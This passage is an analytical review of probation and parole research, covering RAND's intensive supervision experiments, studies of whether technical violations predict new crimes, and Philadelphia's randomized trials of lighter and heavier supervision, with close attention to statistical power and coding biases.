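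This probably happened in Ventura. Two-thirds of the intensive group had no arrests, so the remaining third must have averaged six or seven a year to bring the group's average to 2.1. Such rates vary so much from person to person that they could easily obscure a real difference between the groups. Dividing each group's total arrests by its total days of freedom would have given a steadier measure. Ventura therefore remains moderately good evidence that very close supervision, with heavy police involvement, can reduce crime.

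### The sites that could not test intensive supervision

The three Georgia sites had a more extreme version of Ventura's problem. Georgia had been running intensive supervision for years, and its controls were in another intensive program. In Atlanta and Macon, the controls met their officers more often than the experimental group did. The lack of a difference in arrests there therefore can't show whether close supervision works.

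The Waycross experiment unintentionally tested the effect of frequent drug testing. Both groups had about 22 meetings a month, but one took 14.2 drug tests a month and the other took 1.6. Violations were only slightly more common in the heavily tested group, at 38% compared with 31%, which is surprising if frequent testing inevitably produces violations. However, the percentages are consistent with groups of about 26 people, so two or three individuals could account for the whole gap.

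Marion County, Oregon, and Milwaukee were the only sites to try prison diversion, which puts people in the program instead of prison. Marion County set such strict conditions that it ran out of candidates. It excluded anyone with a past violent offence and many burglars, and a local judge also required each person's consent. The published percentages are consistent with groups of just 12 people.

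In Milwaukee, judges and officers overruled the random assignments. They sent most of the newly convicted felons in the study to prison, and more than half of those facing revocation to routine probation or parole. Because officials had chosen who went where, the treatment and control groups were no longer comparable. The control group's 3% arrest rate is probably so low because many of its members were in prison, where they could not commit crimes in the community or be stopped by police.

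Because of these failures, the experiments did not test whether intensive supervision could be a cheaper substitute for prison, as legislators had originally hoped. Twelve of the 14 sites did not try to use it that way.

### How large an effect one site could detect

Most of the sites were too small to detect a modest drop in crime. Contra Costa and Ventura had about 83 people in each group. If 30% of people in both groups would normally be arrested, the smallest gap that reaches significance is about

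**1.96 × √(2 × 0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 83) = 0.14, or 14 percentage points.**

A program would have to cut the arrest rate roughly in half, from 30% to 16%, to pass this test. If it really cut the rate to 20%, which most people would call a great success, a trial of this size would have only about a one in three chance of finding a significant difference. In Santa Fe, even a 20-point gap in arrests was not significant, which suggests that the groups there were smaller still.

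Petersilia and Turner knew when they planned the trials that the groups would be too small to detect small differences. They aimed for 75 people per group because officers couldn't handle more at the planned level of contact. They calculated that groups of that size had an 87% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 70% to 45%. To detect differences of 5 to 10 points, they would have needed almost 400 per group.

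The experiments' planning figures were optimistic for arrests. A failure rate of 70% is realistic if failures include missed appointments and failed drug tests, but only about a third of participants had a new arrest. Petersilia and Turner noted that successful correctional programs tend to reduce failures by 20 to 25%. With an arrest rate of 30%, that would be a drop of 6 to 8 points, too small for any single site to detect reliably.

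So "no significant difference" at one site is weak evidence that supervision had no effect on crime. The sites combined give better evidence. With 1,000 people in each group, a difference of about 4 percentage points would be significant. The eight useful sites together had fewer people than that, but enough that a 10-point fall in arrests across them would very probably have shown up. Arrests were higher in the intensive group at seven of the eight.

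### What it cost

Supervision, custody and court hearings cost about $7,200 per person over the year in the 12 programs that didn't try to replace prison, compared with about $4,700 for the controls on routine supervision, both in the prices of the time. As with arrests, the two averages cover different sites.

Officers' salaries were only part of the cost of supervision. In California, Petersilia and Turner counted the cost of every day each person spent on probation, in jail or in prison, then added the cost of processing each arrest or violation. Departments usually put the cost of routine probation at $300 to $2,000 a year. Including time in custody raised it to between $4,000 and $6,100, before court costs, because so many people on routine probation also spent time in jail or prison. Intensive supervision in Contra Costa and Los Angeles added $1,500 to $1,900.

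These figures leave out costs to victims, so a program that prevented serious crimes could have been worth the extra money. RAND did not find a reduction in arrests that would justify assuming any program prevented such crimes.

A year of intensive supervision costs about $4,000, compared with about $12,000 for a year in prison. But for someone who would otherwise have served three months in prison, at a cost of $3,000, a year of supervision is more expensive, even before counting any time the person spends in jail for breaking its rules.

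### Success as punishment

Petersilia and Turner argued that intensive supervision worked as punishment, and they did not conclude that states should abandon it. Routine probation in California often meant little more than waiting to see whether police made another arrest, and Petersilia and Turner thought this was too lenient for felons with serious records. Intensive programs imposed real restrictions and enforced them. *Intensive Probation and Parole* likewise defends developing the programs further as part of a range of sentences between probation and prison.

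Some offenders evidently found the programs harsh. In Marion County, Oregon, a quarter or a third of eligible offenders chose prison instead (Petersilia and Turner's publications give both figures). Oregon's prisons were so crowded that a person with a one-year sentence would probably get out early, whereas the program lasted the full year, so this choice doesn't necessarily mean that a day of supervision is worse than a day in prison.

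The trials can show that intensive supervision was a heavier punishment, but whether people deserved it is a moral judgment. Even someone who thinks they did might object to how the programs distributed the punishment. Much of the extra severity came from jail and prison terms for technical violations, so it fell mainly on people who used drugs or missed appointments. Someone who kept every appointment but secretly committed burglaries would have avoided much of this. Petersilia and Turner questioned prison for technical violations, partly because violators in California were no more likely than others to have a new arrest.

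### Was it intensive enough?

Defenders of intensive supervision could argue that RAND never really tested it. Petersilia herself raises the possibility that under two hours of contact a month, assuming 20 minutes per meeting, was not enough. In California, participants spent an average of only about six months of the follow-up year on intensive supervision, because many were in custody, had absconded or had left the program for other reasons.

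The programs RAND tested were typical of their time. Petersilia and Turner cite a 1986 survey by the criminologist James Byrne, who found that intensive programs nationwide averaged 10 to 12 contacts of all kinds each month. Los Angeles averaged about ten, Contra Costa 13 and Ventura 28, close to the highest level in the survey. RAND's results don't rule out benefits from much stricter supervision.

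Comparisons between sites don't settle whether more contact would have helped. Macon's participants had almost five times as many meetings as Seattle's, and their arrest rates were 42% and 46% respectively, but the two cities had chosen different offenders and had different police forces. Ventura provides better evidence because it assigned the extra contact by lottery, and its results support the view that enough contact can work.

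Providing much more contact would be hard. Petersilia gives 25 people as a typical intensive caseload. An officer who spent just under two hours a month with each person would be in meetings for about 48 hours a month. Tripling the contact would take about 145 hours, nearly a full working month, and leave almost no time for travel, paperwork or the court hearings that result when closer supervision uncovers more violations.

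## Whether minor violations foretell new crimes

Jailing people for technical violations is an efficient way to protect the public only if those who break the rules are also more likely to commit crimes. Two studies of the RAND data found no sign that they are, and one of them found that violators were less likely to be arrested later. But both studies had flaws that could hide a real connection. A newer study from North Carolina estimates that four in ten rule-breakers would reoffend if they were spared harsh punishment. Overall, the evidence suggests that violations modestly predict new crime, and that some kinds predict it better than others.

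### The signalling hypothesis

The signalling hypothesis is the claim that technical violations show that a person is likely to commit new crimes. Souryal traces the idea of a signal to the economist Michael Spence, who studied how employers use education to judge productivity they can't observe. A signal works only if it is easier to send for people who have the hidden quality. An employer can learn something from a degree if productive people find it easier to get one, as an officer can from perfect attendance if people who have given up crime find it easier to keep appointments.

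Some violations may be a sign of poverty rather than of future crime. Someone with no money will struggle to pay supervision fees, and appointments are harder to keep when reaching the office takes three buses.

Probation and parole workers may treat a violation as a sign of undetected crimes or as a warning of crimes to come. Souryal quotes a parole worker who expected that a man who failed enough drug tests would turn to theft, perhaps by selling his mother's television or stealing a carton of cigarettes.

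Suppose an officer supervises 100 people, 30 of whom would commit a new crime this year, and 20 of the 100 break a rule. If violations predict new crimes well, those 20 might include 12 future offenders. If violations are unrelated to new crimes, the 20 will include about six, and jailing them would prevent no more crime than jailing 20 people chosen at random.

Other reasons to enforce the rules hold even if minor violations don't predict new crimes. Revocation punishes defiance, may deter other people on the caseload, and reassures judges that the program is serious. But the argument that jailing violators protects the public from crimes they would commit themselves depends on minor violations predicting new crimes.

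### RAND's tests in California

Petersilia and Turner wrote that nobody had previously tested whether technical violations were related to arrests. They calculated the correlation between each person's number of violations and number of arrests. A correlation of 1 means the two rise together in perfect proportion, −1 means one falls steadily as the other rises, and 0 means there is no such pattern. Bold marks the statistically significant figures.

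| County | Intensive | Control | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contra Costa | 0.13 | −0.01 | 0.06 |
| Ventura | 0.15 | 0.20 | **0.16** |
| Los Angeles | −0.08 (−0.15 with electronic monitoring) | **−0.29** | −0.15 |

These correlations are weak. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one measure that is associated with the other, so even a correlation of −0.29 corresponds to only about 8%.

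Petersilia and Turner mainly asked whether *enforcing* the rules prevented crime. If it did, people with more violations should have had fewer arrests, but only the Los Angeles control group showed a significant negative correlation between the two. If violations also foretell crime, people who break more rules would commit more crimes, which would push the correlation up. The two effects could cancel out, so a correlation near zero can't rule out either.

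Petersilia and Turner expected drug violations to be a better sign of new crime, because earlier research had found that offenders commit more crime when they are using drugs. In Contra Costa, 24% of people with a drug violation had a new arrest, compared with 30% of those without one. The figures were 35% and 44% in Ventura, and 23% and 34% in Los Angeles. None of the differences was significant, either for all arrests or for violent, property and drug arrests separately.

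People with drug violations may have had fewer arrests only because they spent more time in jail. In Contra Costa, their monthly risk of arrest while free would have matched everyone else's if they had been free for about 23% less of the year. The comparison also ignored whether the violation came before or after the arrest.

Petersilia and Turner removed every technical violation that resulted solely from an arrest. A new arrest always breaches probation, so some officers automatically file a violation when they learn of an arrest. Including these violations would have counted the same event twice and created a false link between violations and arrests.

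### Souryal's reanalysis of ten sites

Souryal's dissertation used RAND's records on 1,037 people at ten of the 14 sites. She left out the two prison-diversion programs and the two Texas parole programs. She first tested whether a violation charge predicted a later arrest. She took each person's first violation and first arrest, and counted the violation only if it came before the arrest.

She then used logistic regression, which estimates the probability of an outcome from several characteristics at once. Her models accounted for characteristics such as age, criminal record, employment, amount of supervision and site. They also separated violations that led to custody from those that did not.

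The "actual" columns below show the percentage of people who were arrested. The "predicted" columns show the model's estimate for an otherwise typical person.

| Sites | Actual, earlier violation | Actual, no earlier violation | Predicted, violation and custody | Predicted, violation without custody | Predicted, no violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 28 | 37 | 22 | 22 | 44 |
| California (3) | 23 | 46 | 16 | 21 | 55 |
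| Georgia (3) | 24 | 15 | 5 | 8 | 28 |
| Other four | 34 | 32 | No significant difference | No significant difference | – |

Across all ten sites, offenders charged with a violation were half as likely to be arrested as those who were not, which is the opposite of what the signalling hypothesis predicts. Most of this difference came from California. At the other four sites, Des Moines, Santa Fe, Seattle and Winchester, violators were about as likely to be arrested as other offenders.

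In Georgia, the raw figures and the model give opposite results. Nearly everyone in Macon had a violation, and Macon also had far more arrests than Atlanta or Waycross, so combining the three cities makes violators look riskier. The model corrects for this by comparing people within each city, but its estimates are uncertain because the whole Georgia sample had only 31 arrests.

Souryal also separated the violations by type. In the full sample, the predicted chance of arrest was 13% after a drug or alcohol violation, compared with 45% for people with no violation. But absconding, or disappearing from supervision, raised the predicted chance of arrest by 24 percentage points at the four sites outside California and Georgia. About 80% of the later arrests were for property, violent or drug crimes, which suggests that police weren't simply picking up absconders on the warrants agencies usually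 issue for them.

In California, absconding went with a very low chance of arrest, but it was the first violation for only 20 people there.

### How the coding could produce this result

Souryal's rule about the order of events sorts people partly by whether they had an arrest, though it sounds reasonable because a violation can only foretell an arrest that comes later. If police arrested someone in March and his supervising officer first charged him with a violation in May, Souryal put him in the group with no violation. Her figures imply that this happened to 92 people.

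This can make violators look safe even when violations and arrests are unrelated. Suppose that of 1,000 people, 600 have a violation and 320 have an arrest. If the two are unrelated, 192 people will have both. In Souryal's data the violation came first in 61% of such cases, which here would be 117 people.

- **The violation group** contains those 117 people and the 408 who have only a violation. Of these 525 people, 22% have an arrest.
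- **The no-violation group** contains the other 475 people, including 75 whose arrest came before their violation. Of these, 43% have an arrest.

In this example, a violation therefore appears to halve the risk of arrest, even though the two are unrelated. Souryal's model gave almost the same figures, 22% and 44%. The problem comes from how she formed the groups, so adjusting for age or criminal record doesn't solve it.

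Her raw figures, 28% and 37%, are closer together than the coding rule alone would make them, which suggests that violators were somewhat *more* likely than others to be arrested. The totals, ignoring the order of events, also suggest this. Of the 614 people with any violation, 236 (38%) were arrested, compared with 97 (23%) of the 423 with none.

That comparison probably exaggerates the link, since an officer may look harder at someone after an arrest and then find violations. A fairer test would start with everyone who was free at, say, three months and had not yet been arrested. It would then compare later arrests among those who had already broken a rule and those who hadn't, counting only the days they were free. RAND's public data did not give the dates of jail stays, so Souryal could not have run this test in full.

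### Custody, deterrence or different people

Souryal did not discuss this problem with her coding. She considered three other reasons why violators might have fewer arrests.

Custody is the most obvious explanation for violators' low predicted risk of arrest, since about 31% of her sample had a violation that led to confinement. But the predicted risk was just as low for violators who stayed free, so she concluded that custody could not be the whole explanation. Her measure recorded only whether a person had been confined, not for how long.

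Deterrence is another possibility. Souryal found that after a violation charge, people had more meetings, phone calls, checks and drug tests, which may have made them stop offending for fear of getting caught. However, the RAND trials randomly assigned people to closer supervision, usually much closer, and arrests did not fall at most sites. It therefore seems unlikely that the increase in supervision after a violation would cut arrests in half. The shock of the charge or the threat of prison might have had more effect, but Souryal's data could not show whether it did.

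The remaining possibility is that the people who break the rules are not the ones who commit crimes. One man might use cocaine and miss appointments but never steal, while another keeps every appointment and burgles houses. Many criminologists doubt that the two groups are so separate. Michael Gottfredson and Travis Hirschi argued that crime, drug use and reckless driving all come from low self-control. If so, someone who can't keep to a curfew should be a worse risk in other ways too.

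In her second test, Souryal divided people into those with neither a violation nor an arrest, a violation only, an arrest only, or both. She reasoned that if one underlying tendency produced both violations and arrests, characteristics such as age and criminal record should have the same effect on each outcome. The effects clearly differed. Longer criminal records were associated with violations, alone or combined with an arrest, but not with arrests alone.

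However, the test was too strict. Suppose one tendency lies behind both events, and each extra year of age multiplies the odds of a violation and the odds of an arrest by 0.95 each. If the two events are otherwise independent, an extra year multiplies the odds of having both, as opposed to neither, by 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. Age would have a larger effect on having both than on having either one alone, so Souryal's test would reject a single tendency even though it existed.

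The result for criminal records is better evidence of separate causes, since these records also differ between people with only a violation and people with only an arrest. But the result could partly reflect officers' decisions. An officer may warn a first offender who misses an appointment, but charge someone who has ten convictions with a violation for the same thing.

### Missed appointments and failed tests

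Studies of defendants awaiting trial give the signalling hypothesis more support. Souryal describes a program in Washington, D.C., that required defendants who had tested positive for drugs at arrest to return for regular tests. Christy Visher found that 56% of those who skipped the first test were later rearrested or missed a court date, compared with 39% of those who took it and failed and 22% of those who passed.

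Part of this is unsurprising, because people who miss one appointment tend to miss others, and Visher's outcome included missed court dates. But Toborg and colleagues, who studied the same program, looked at arrests separately and found that people who kept turning up for tests were less likely to be arrested again. Whether their tests were clean made no significant difference.

This fits Souryal's results for absconding. Someone who drops out of contact altogether seems a worse risk than someone who comes in and fails a drug test, although a failed test may look more like evidence of crime.

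A single drug test seems to be a poor predictor of a new arrest. William Rhodes and colleagues reanalysed eight sets of data on tests taken at arrest, and heroin was the only drug for which a positive test consistently predicted a new arrest. Criminal history was the best predictor. The researchers suggested that one test is uninformative because it can't distinguish heavy users from occasional ones.

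Even if drug tests predict crime well, testing may not be a good way to prevent it. In an Arizona experiment, defendants randomly assigned to drug monitoring had just as much misconduct before trial as the other defendants.

### North Carolina's 2011 reform

Judges lock up many violators, so nobody can see what they would have done if they had stayed free. A change in the law can help researchers find out. In 2011 North Carolina reduced the use of prison for technical violations of probation. Rose (2021) used the state's administrative records to study what followed, in a *Quarterly Journal of Economics* article titled *Who Gets a Second Chance?*

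Suppose that, in such a natural experiment, a reform keeps 50 violators out of prison for every 1,000 people on probation, and 20 more people per 1,000 commit a new crime than before. If nothing else has changed, those 20 must be among the 50 whom judges would previously have imprisoned. So 40% of those 50 committed a new crime when left free.

The real estimate in *Who Gets a Second Chance?* is also that 40% of rule-breakers would go on to commit crimes if they escaped harsh punishment. This is much better evidence than a comparison of violators with other people in the RAND files, because it deals directly with the custody problem. The estimate still assumes that policing and crime did not change for other reasons at about the same time. Official records also miss undetected crimes, so the true share may be higher.

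Supporters of strict enforcement can fairly point out that 40% is a lot, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that most rule-breakers are harmless but disorganized. Yet if a judge imprisoned ten of them, six would not have reoffended. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious the other four's crimes would have been and whether prison would prevent those crimes or only postpone them.

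How strong a signal 40% is depends on how often people who keep the rules reoffend. If they reoffended equally often, a violation would have no predictive value. In the RAND data, 23% of people without violations were arrested, against 38% of those with violations, though this comparison ignores whether the violation or the arrest came first. Together, the two studies suggest that violations are a real but moderate signal of new crimes.

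### Why closer watching can weaken the signal

Rose reports that rule violations are significantly more common among black offenders. A higher violation rate in one group could reflect a higher risk of crime, but it could also arise because officers watch that group more closely or because its members have less money for fees. In the last two cases, a violation is weaker evidence that someone in that group will commit a new crime.

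In a hypothetical example, two groups of 100 people on probation each include 30 who would reoffend. In the first group, officers record violations by 20 of those 30 and by 20 of the other 70, so half of the recorded violators would reoffend. In the second group, officers check more closely and record violations by 25 of the 30 and by 50 of the 70, so only a third of the recorded violators would reoffend. If judges imprisoned every recorded violator, they would lock up 20 people in the first group who would not have reoffended and 50 in the second, although the two groups are equally dangerous.

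Intensive supervision can weaken the signal in the same way. In the earlier example, a man who would fail a drug test on 20% of days had a 41% chance of failing at least once in a year of Contra Costa's routine testing, and a 99% chance in its intensive program. For a lighter user, who would fail on 3% of days, the chances were 7% and 46%. The heavier user was therefore about six times as likely as the lighter user to fail at least one test on routine probation, but only about twice as likely in the intensive program.

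The extra tests still help distinguish heavy users from light ones, but only if an officer counts the failures. Over the year the heavy user would fail about four tests and the light user fewer than one. A program that revokes probation at the first failure loses this information.

Souryal analysed the intensive and control groups separately and found no significant difference in the link between violations and arrests. But the problem with the order of events affected both groups, so this comparison is weak evidence on whether violations predict arrests less well under intensive supervision.

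### RAND's check for detection bias

Petersilia and Turner tried to check whether a detection effect had inflated the failure rates in the intensive programs. Within each group, they calculated correlations between a person's total number of contacts and four measures of failure:

- whether the person had any arrest
- whether the person had any technical violation
- the number of arrests
- the number of technical violations

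Contacts included meetings, drug tests, monitoring checks and conversations with relatives, employers and others. If contact exposes misconduct, people with more contacts should have had more recorded failures. Petersilia and Turner found no positive relationship between the two in any group. They concluded that the extra opportunities to observe failure had not artificially raised recidivism rates in the intensive programs.

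This conclusion is much too strong. Missing an appointment is one of the most common violations, and it also leaves the person with one fewer contact. Someone who is jailed or absconds also stops having ordinary contacts for a while. Both facts would lower the correlation and could easily hide a detection effect. Officers also saw people more often after a violation, which further complicates the interpretation.

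Looking within groups also lost the benefit of random assignment, because differences within a group mostly reflect how people behaved and how officers responded to them. When Petersilia and Turner combined the two groups in Contra Costa, people with more contacts did have more violations, with a significant correlation of 0.18. They noted that this mirrored the county's main result, in which the intensive group had many more violations than the controls. Either closer checking or stricter rules could produce this pattern.

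Petersilia and Turner acknowledged that they could have estimated the bias directly if they had known how people really behaved, perhaps by asking them. Suppose both groups confidentially reported using drugs on the same number of days, but officers recorded twice as many drug violations in the intensive group. The extra violations would then be due to closer detection. If the intensive group also reported more drug use, some of the increase would be real. People lie about drugs and crime, and those under closer supervision may have more reason to. Interviewers who don't work for the probation department could reduce this problem, and could also ask about burglaries and other crimes that never led to an arrest.

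## The Philadelphia trials of more and less supervision

Philadelphia's Adult Probation and Parole Department later ran two randomized trials that were much larger than most of RAND's. One halved supervision for people the department considered low-risk, and the other greatly increased supervision for men the department considered high-risk. Neither change detectably affected the share of people charged with new crimes. But closer supervision led to violation hearings and jail for many more of the high-risk men.

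### How the department forecast risk

Before 2005, Philadelphia's probation and parole department supervised most people in much the same way, meeting them for 10 to 15 minutes once a month. That year, its leaders asked criminologists at the University of Pennsylvania to help them concentrate on the people most likely to commit violence.

The researchers used a statistical method called a random forest, which combines the forecasts of many decision trees, each built from a different sample of past cases. A decision tree uses a series of questions, such as whether someone is under 25 or has been in jail before, to make a forecast about that person. People qualified for the low-risk trial if more than half the trees predicted that they would not be charged with a serious crime within two years. Serious crimes were murder, attempted murder, aggravated assault, robbery and sex offences.

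In *Classifying Adult Probationers by Forecasting Future Offending*, Barnes and Hyatt (2012) describe the model used during the high-risk trial. They built it from 50,000 past cases and 48 pieces of information about each, including criminal record, age and neighbourhood. It labelled people high-risk if it predicted a serious offence within two years, moderate-risk if it predicted only lesser offences, and low-risk if it predicted no offences.

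The department thought it worse to miss a future violent offender than to watch someone needlessly, so the researchers built the models to make the second mistake more often. In a later version, only 38% of the people labelled high-risk were charged with a serious offence within two years, though that was still about four times the rate for everyone on the caseload.

### Half the visits for low-risk people

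The first trial began in October 2007. Barnes and colleagues randomly assigned 800 people to low-intensity supervision and left 759 under ordinary supervision. The forecast classed these people as low-risk, although they had an average of 21 previous criminal charges and nearly two-thirds had been in the local jail.

Two officers supervised the entire low-intensity group, with a target caseload of 400 people each. Over the year, the average caseload was 323 in the low-intensity group and 135 in the control group. The plan was one office visit and one phone call every six months, with drug tests only if a court had ordered them. Officers sought an arrest warrant only after six months without contact, and they could withdraw the warrant without penalty if the person came in voluntarily.

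Ordinary supervision was supposed to involve monthly visits, but people in the control group made 4.5 a year, and those in the low-intensity group made 2.4. The trial therefore cut already light supervision by about half, much less than planned.

The table shows the results after one year. The last column gives the difference in percentage points with a 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data. The intervals are approximations based on the published percentages and group sizes.

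| Outcome | Low-intensity (%) | Ordinary (%) | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any new charge | 16.0 | 15.0 | +1.0 (−2.6 to +4.6) |
| Serious charge | 1.6 | 3.0 | −1.4 (−2.9 to +0.1) |
| Violent charge | 2.5 | 4.0 | −1.5 (−3.3 to +0.3) |
| Any time in local jail | 15.0 | 16.5 | −1.5 (−5.1 to +2.1) |

All four intervals include zero, so none of the differences is statistically significant. The two groups also committed their first new offences at about the same pace.

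The trial probably understates the effect of low-intensity supervision, whether helpful or harmful. After assignment, the department found that 142 of the 800 people in the low-intensity group were ineligible, often because a court had ordered them into a drug program that needed closer monitoring. They received ordinary supervision, but Barnes and colleagues rightly kept them in the low-intensity group for the analysis, because removing them could have introduced differences between the two groups that random assignment had prevented.

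Gill (2010) extended the follow-up to two years in *The Effects of Sanction Intensity on Criminal Conduct*. Two groups with the same share of people charged could still differ in how often or how soon they offended, so she examined those outcomes too. She found no evidence that reduced supervision increased reoffending.

Gill also suggests that lighter supervision might itself deter crime. Officers told people in the low-intensity group that an arrest would send them back to ordinary supervision, so they had a privilege to lose. If that threat prevented some crimes, it could have offset a small increase caused by fewer visits.

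### Weekly meetings for high-risk men

Between May 2010 and April 2011, the department assigned 447 men with high-risk forecasts to intensive supervision and 385 to ordinary supervision. Their average age was 29, and about 95% had been incarcerated before. A third group of 457 men received intensive supervision and cognitive behavioural therapy classes, and fewer of them were charged with new offences.

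According to CrimeSolutions, the intensive program required a weekly meeting at the department's central office and a monthly drug test. Officers were supposed to supervise no more than 50 people each, which would leave time for monthly home visits. Under a zero-tolerance policy, they were also to pursue every rule violation fully. The control group had monthly office visits, no home visits and fewer drug tests. Hyatt and Barnes confirm in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Impact of Intensive Supervision* that the intensive group did receive more office contacts, home visits and drug tests.

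*The Impact of Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy on the Recidivism of High Risk Probationers* (Hyatt, 2013) describes how the researchers kept the assignments secret. When a man reported to the intake office, a computer program forecast his risk, checked whether he was eligible and randomly assigned him to a group. If it assigned him to ordinary supervision, it labelled him moderate-risk and sent him to an officer who handled such cases. The officers didn't know which of their cases were in the trial, and many didn't know there was a trial. This prevented them from giving participants special attention or overruling the assignments, as officials had done at RAND's Milwaukee site.

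The blinding also led officers in the intensive units to believe that their men were dangerous, and the controls' officers to believe that theirs were not, even though the forecasts for both groups were the same. These beliefs alone might change how officers responded to a missed appointment. The trial therefore measured the combined effect of the high-risk label, the extra contact and the zero-tolerance policy.

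The chance of being assigned to ordinary supervision also rose during the trial, from 16% to 30%, because the department had to keep caseloads manageable. This could have made the groups unequal if the men arriving at intake had changed over the same months. But the groups were similar at the start of supervision, so the change in odds probably had little effect.

These are the results after one year:

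| Outcome | Intensive (%) | Ordinary (%) | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any new charge | 40.5 | 41.6 | −1.1 (−7.8 to +5.6) |
| Absconded | 27.3 | 16.1 | +11.2 (+5.7 to +16.7) |
| Any time in local jail | 67.6 | 55.3 | +12.3 (+5.7 to +18.9) |
| Violation hearing | 29.0 | 12.4 | +16.6 (+11.3 to +21.9) |

The two groups also had similar rates of new charges for violent, property and drug offences. First arrests came at almost the same pace in both groups, although Hyatt and Barnes (2015), in *Intensive community supervision for high risk offenders does little to reduce crime*, had thought close supervision might reveal crimes sooner.

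At least 27% of the intensive group went to jail without being charged with a new offence in Philadelphia. In that group, 67.6% of the men were jailed and 40.5% had a new charge. The 27% is a minimum because it assumes that every man with a new charge was jailed. The same calculation gives at least 14% for the controls.

### Why more men absconded

Hyatt and Barnes describe absconding as failing to report for so long that the department issued a warrant. CrimeSolutions gives a more exact definition, under which a man had potentially absconded once he missed two scheduled contacts in a row without an excuse. A man who reports weekly can meet that definition in eight days, while one who reports monthly needs at least a month.

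The rule can therefore produce more absconders in the group that reports more often, even if both groups are equally reliable. Suppose a man has a 10% chance of missing any one appointment, regardless of whether he kept the last one. Over a year, he has a 38% chance of missing two in a row if he reports weekly, but only a 10% chance if he reports monthly. Real absences tend to come in runs, which would change these numbers. But someone who disappears for three weeks could still count as an absconder on the weekly schedule and not on the monthly one.

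Some of the increase may be real. A man who has used cocaine and expects a drug test at his next visit has a reason to stay away, and zero tolerance strengthens it. Once he has missed a visit, he faces a penalty for that too if he goes back. Weekly trips to a central office are also hard to fit around a job, and resentment could keep some men away, as defiance theory predicts.

An absconder has no meetings, drug tests or home visits, so an intensive program that drives people away supervises them less. In the RAND data, absconding was one of the few violations that seemed to be associated with more arrests, at least at some sites. In Philadelphia, absconding increased without an increase in new charges, which suggests that much of it was brief or resulted from the stricter schedule. However, the data on new charges came from Philadelphia records, which could have missed crimes by men who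 had left the city.

### How jail affects the count of new charges

As in the RAND trials, time in custody complicates the comparison. If the intensive group spent more of the year in jail, equal shares of new charges could mean that its members offended more often while free. The size of this effect depends on how long they were in jail, which the percentages don't show.

Suppose the only difference in custody was that 12 more men in every 100 went to jail in the intensive group. If each stayed for a month, the group would lose about 1% of its time in the community, too little to matter. If each stayed for six months, it would lose about 6%, and adjusting for that would raise the share of the group with new charges from 40.5% to roughly 43%, slightly above the controls. Jail would have hidden a large increase in offending only if the intensive group's stays were also much longer than the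 controls'.

Time in jail after a new charge doesn't affect this comparison, because a man arrested for robbery in March and held until December has already been counted as charged. A better analysis would measure how long each man was free before his first new charge.

Long stays are possible, since 41% of the department's high-risk caseload was in the local jail in January 2013, compared with 4% of its low-risk caseload. That gap doesn't measure the effect of supervision, because high-risk people are arrested more often anyway. Hyatt sees it as a sign that the policy worked as the department wanted, by removing dangerous people from the community. But if the additional jail time in the trial prevented crimes, it prevented too few to visibly reduce new charges.

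### What "no significant difference" means

CrimeSolutions rates the high-risk program "Ineffective" and the low-risk program "Promising", although neither had a significant effect on new charges. The different ratings make sense because intensive supervision costs more. It has to reduce crime to justify the expense, while low-intensity supervision only has to avoid increasing crime.

The high-risk trial found no significant effect, but this doesn't prove that there was none. The confidence interval runs from 7.8 percentage points fewer men charged to 5.6 points more, or from a 19% reduction to a 13% increase relative to the control group's 41.6%. This narrowly rules out the 20 to 25% reduction that Petersilia and Turner considered typical of successful programs. It doesn't rule out a 10% reduction, which might be worth paying for if the prevented crimes were serious.

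The low-risk trial does not rule out some harm. At the upper end of its confidence interval, low-intensity supervision would raise the share of people charged from 15% to 19.6%, an increase of almost a third. Barnes and colleagues call their sample "exceptionally powerful" because it had a 98% chance of detecting what statisticians conventionally call a small effect. But when 15% of people are charged, a "small" effect by that convention is a rise of about 7 percentage points, to 22%, which a probation chief would hardly consider small.

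The figures for serious charges are more reassuring. Their interval runs from 2.9 points fewer to 0.1 points more, so a substantial increase is unlikely, but the interval is based on only about 36 people with serious charges. Barnes and colleagues claim only that they found no evidence that reduced supervision was unsafe, which is weaker than showing that it was safe.

### What the two trials show together

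The department wanted to cut supervision of low-risk people to free officers to prevent crime by high-risk people. The first trial could support only the cut for low-risk people. Barnes and colleagues wrote in 2010 that the department still needed evidence that more contact would reduce offending by high-risk people. The second trial tested whether it would and produced no evidence that it did.

In July 2012, 42 officers supervised 14,683 low-risk people, according to Hyatt. At 150 people per officer, roughly the previous standard, the department would have needed 98, so light supervision freed about 56 officers. The department had 74 officers for its 4,007 high-risk people, about 48 more than it would have needed at the caseloads it used for moderate-risk people. In effect, it used most of the freed officers for closer supervision that had no detectable effect on new charges.

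Each trial's result is easy to explain on its own. Low-risk people might behave well whether or not anyone watches them, and high-risk men might be too committed to crime for a weekly meeting to matter. Neither explanation would rule out a benefit for the other group. Because the same agency tested both groups, differences in courts, police forces or records can't easily explain the two results.

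Combining the trials also gives a more precise estimate. In each trial, the share of people charged was about one percentage point lower in the more closely supervised group. An average that gives more weight to the more precise trial has an interval from about 4 points lower to 2 points higher. This is only a rough guide, since one trial compared 2.4 visits a year with 4.5 and the other compared monthly appointments with weekly ones.

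The high-risk result also casts doubt on an earlier finding from the RAND data. Barnes and colleagues cite a 2006 reanalysis by Hanley, in which high-risk people who had more contact with their officers had fewer rearrests. But people jailed after an arrest also have fewer contacts, the same problem that weakened RAND's check for detection bias. The high-risk trial in Philadelphia avoided this problem by assigning people at random, and it did not find the benefit.

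Neither trial included people forecast to be moderate-risk, and the high-risk trial included no women. Everyone in both trials had at least some supervision, so the results can't show what would happen if the department stopped supervising people altogether.

Halving visits for low-risk people did not significantly change the share who went to jail, but intensive supervision of high-risk men raised it by 12 percentage points. The zero-tolerance policy may explain much of that increase, but the high-risk men also had far more appointments to miss and more drug tests to fail. A trial that required weekly meetings in both groups and changed only the penalties for violations could separate the effects of surveillance from those of punishment.

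## Trials of swift and certain penalties for violations

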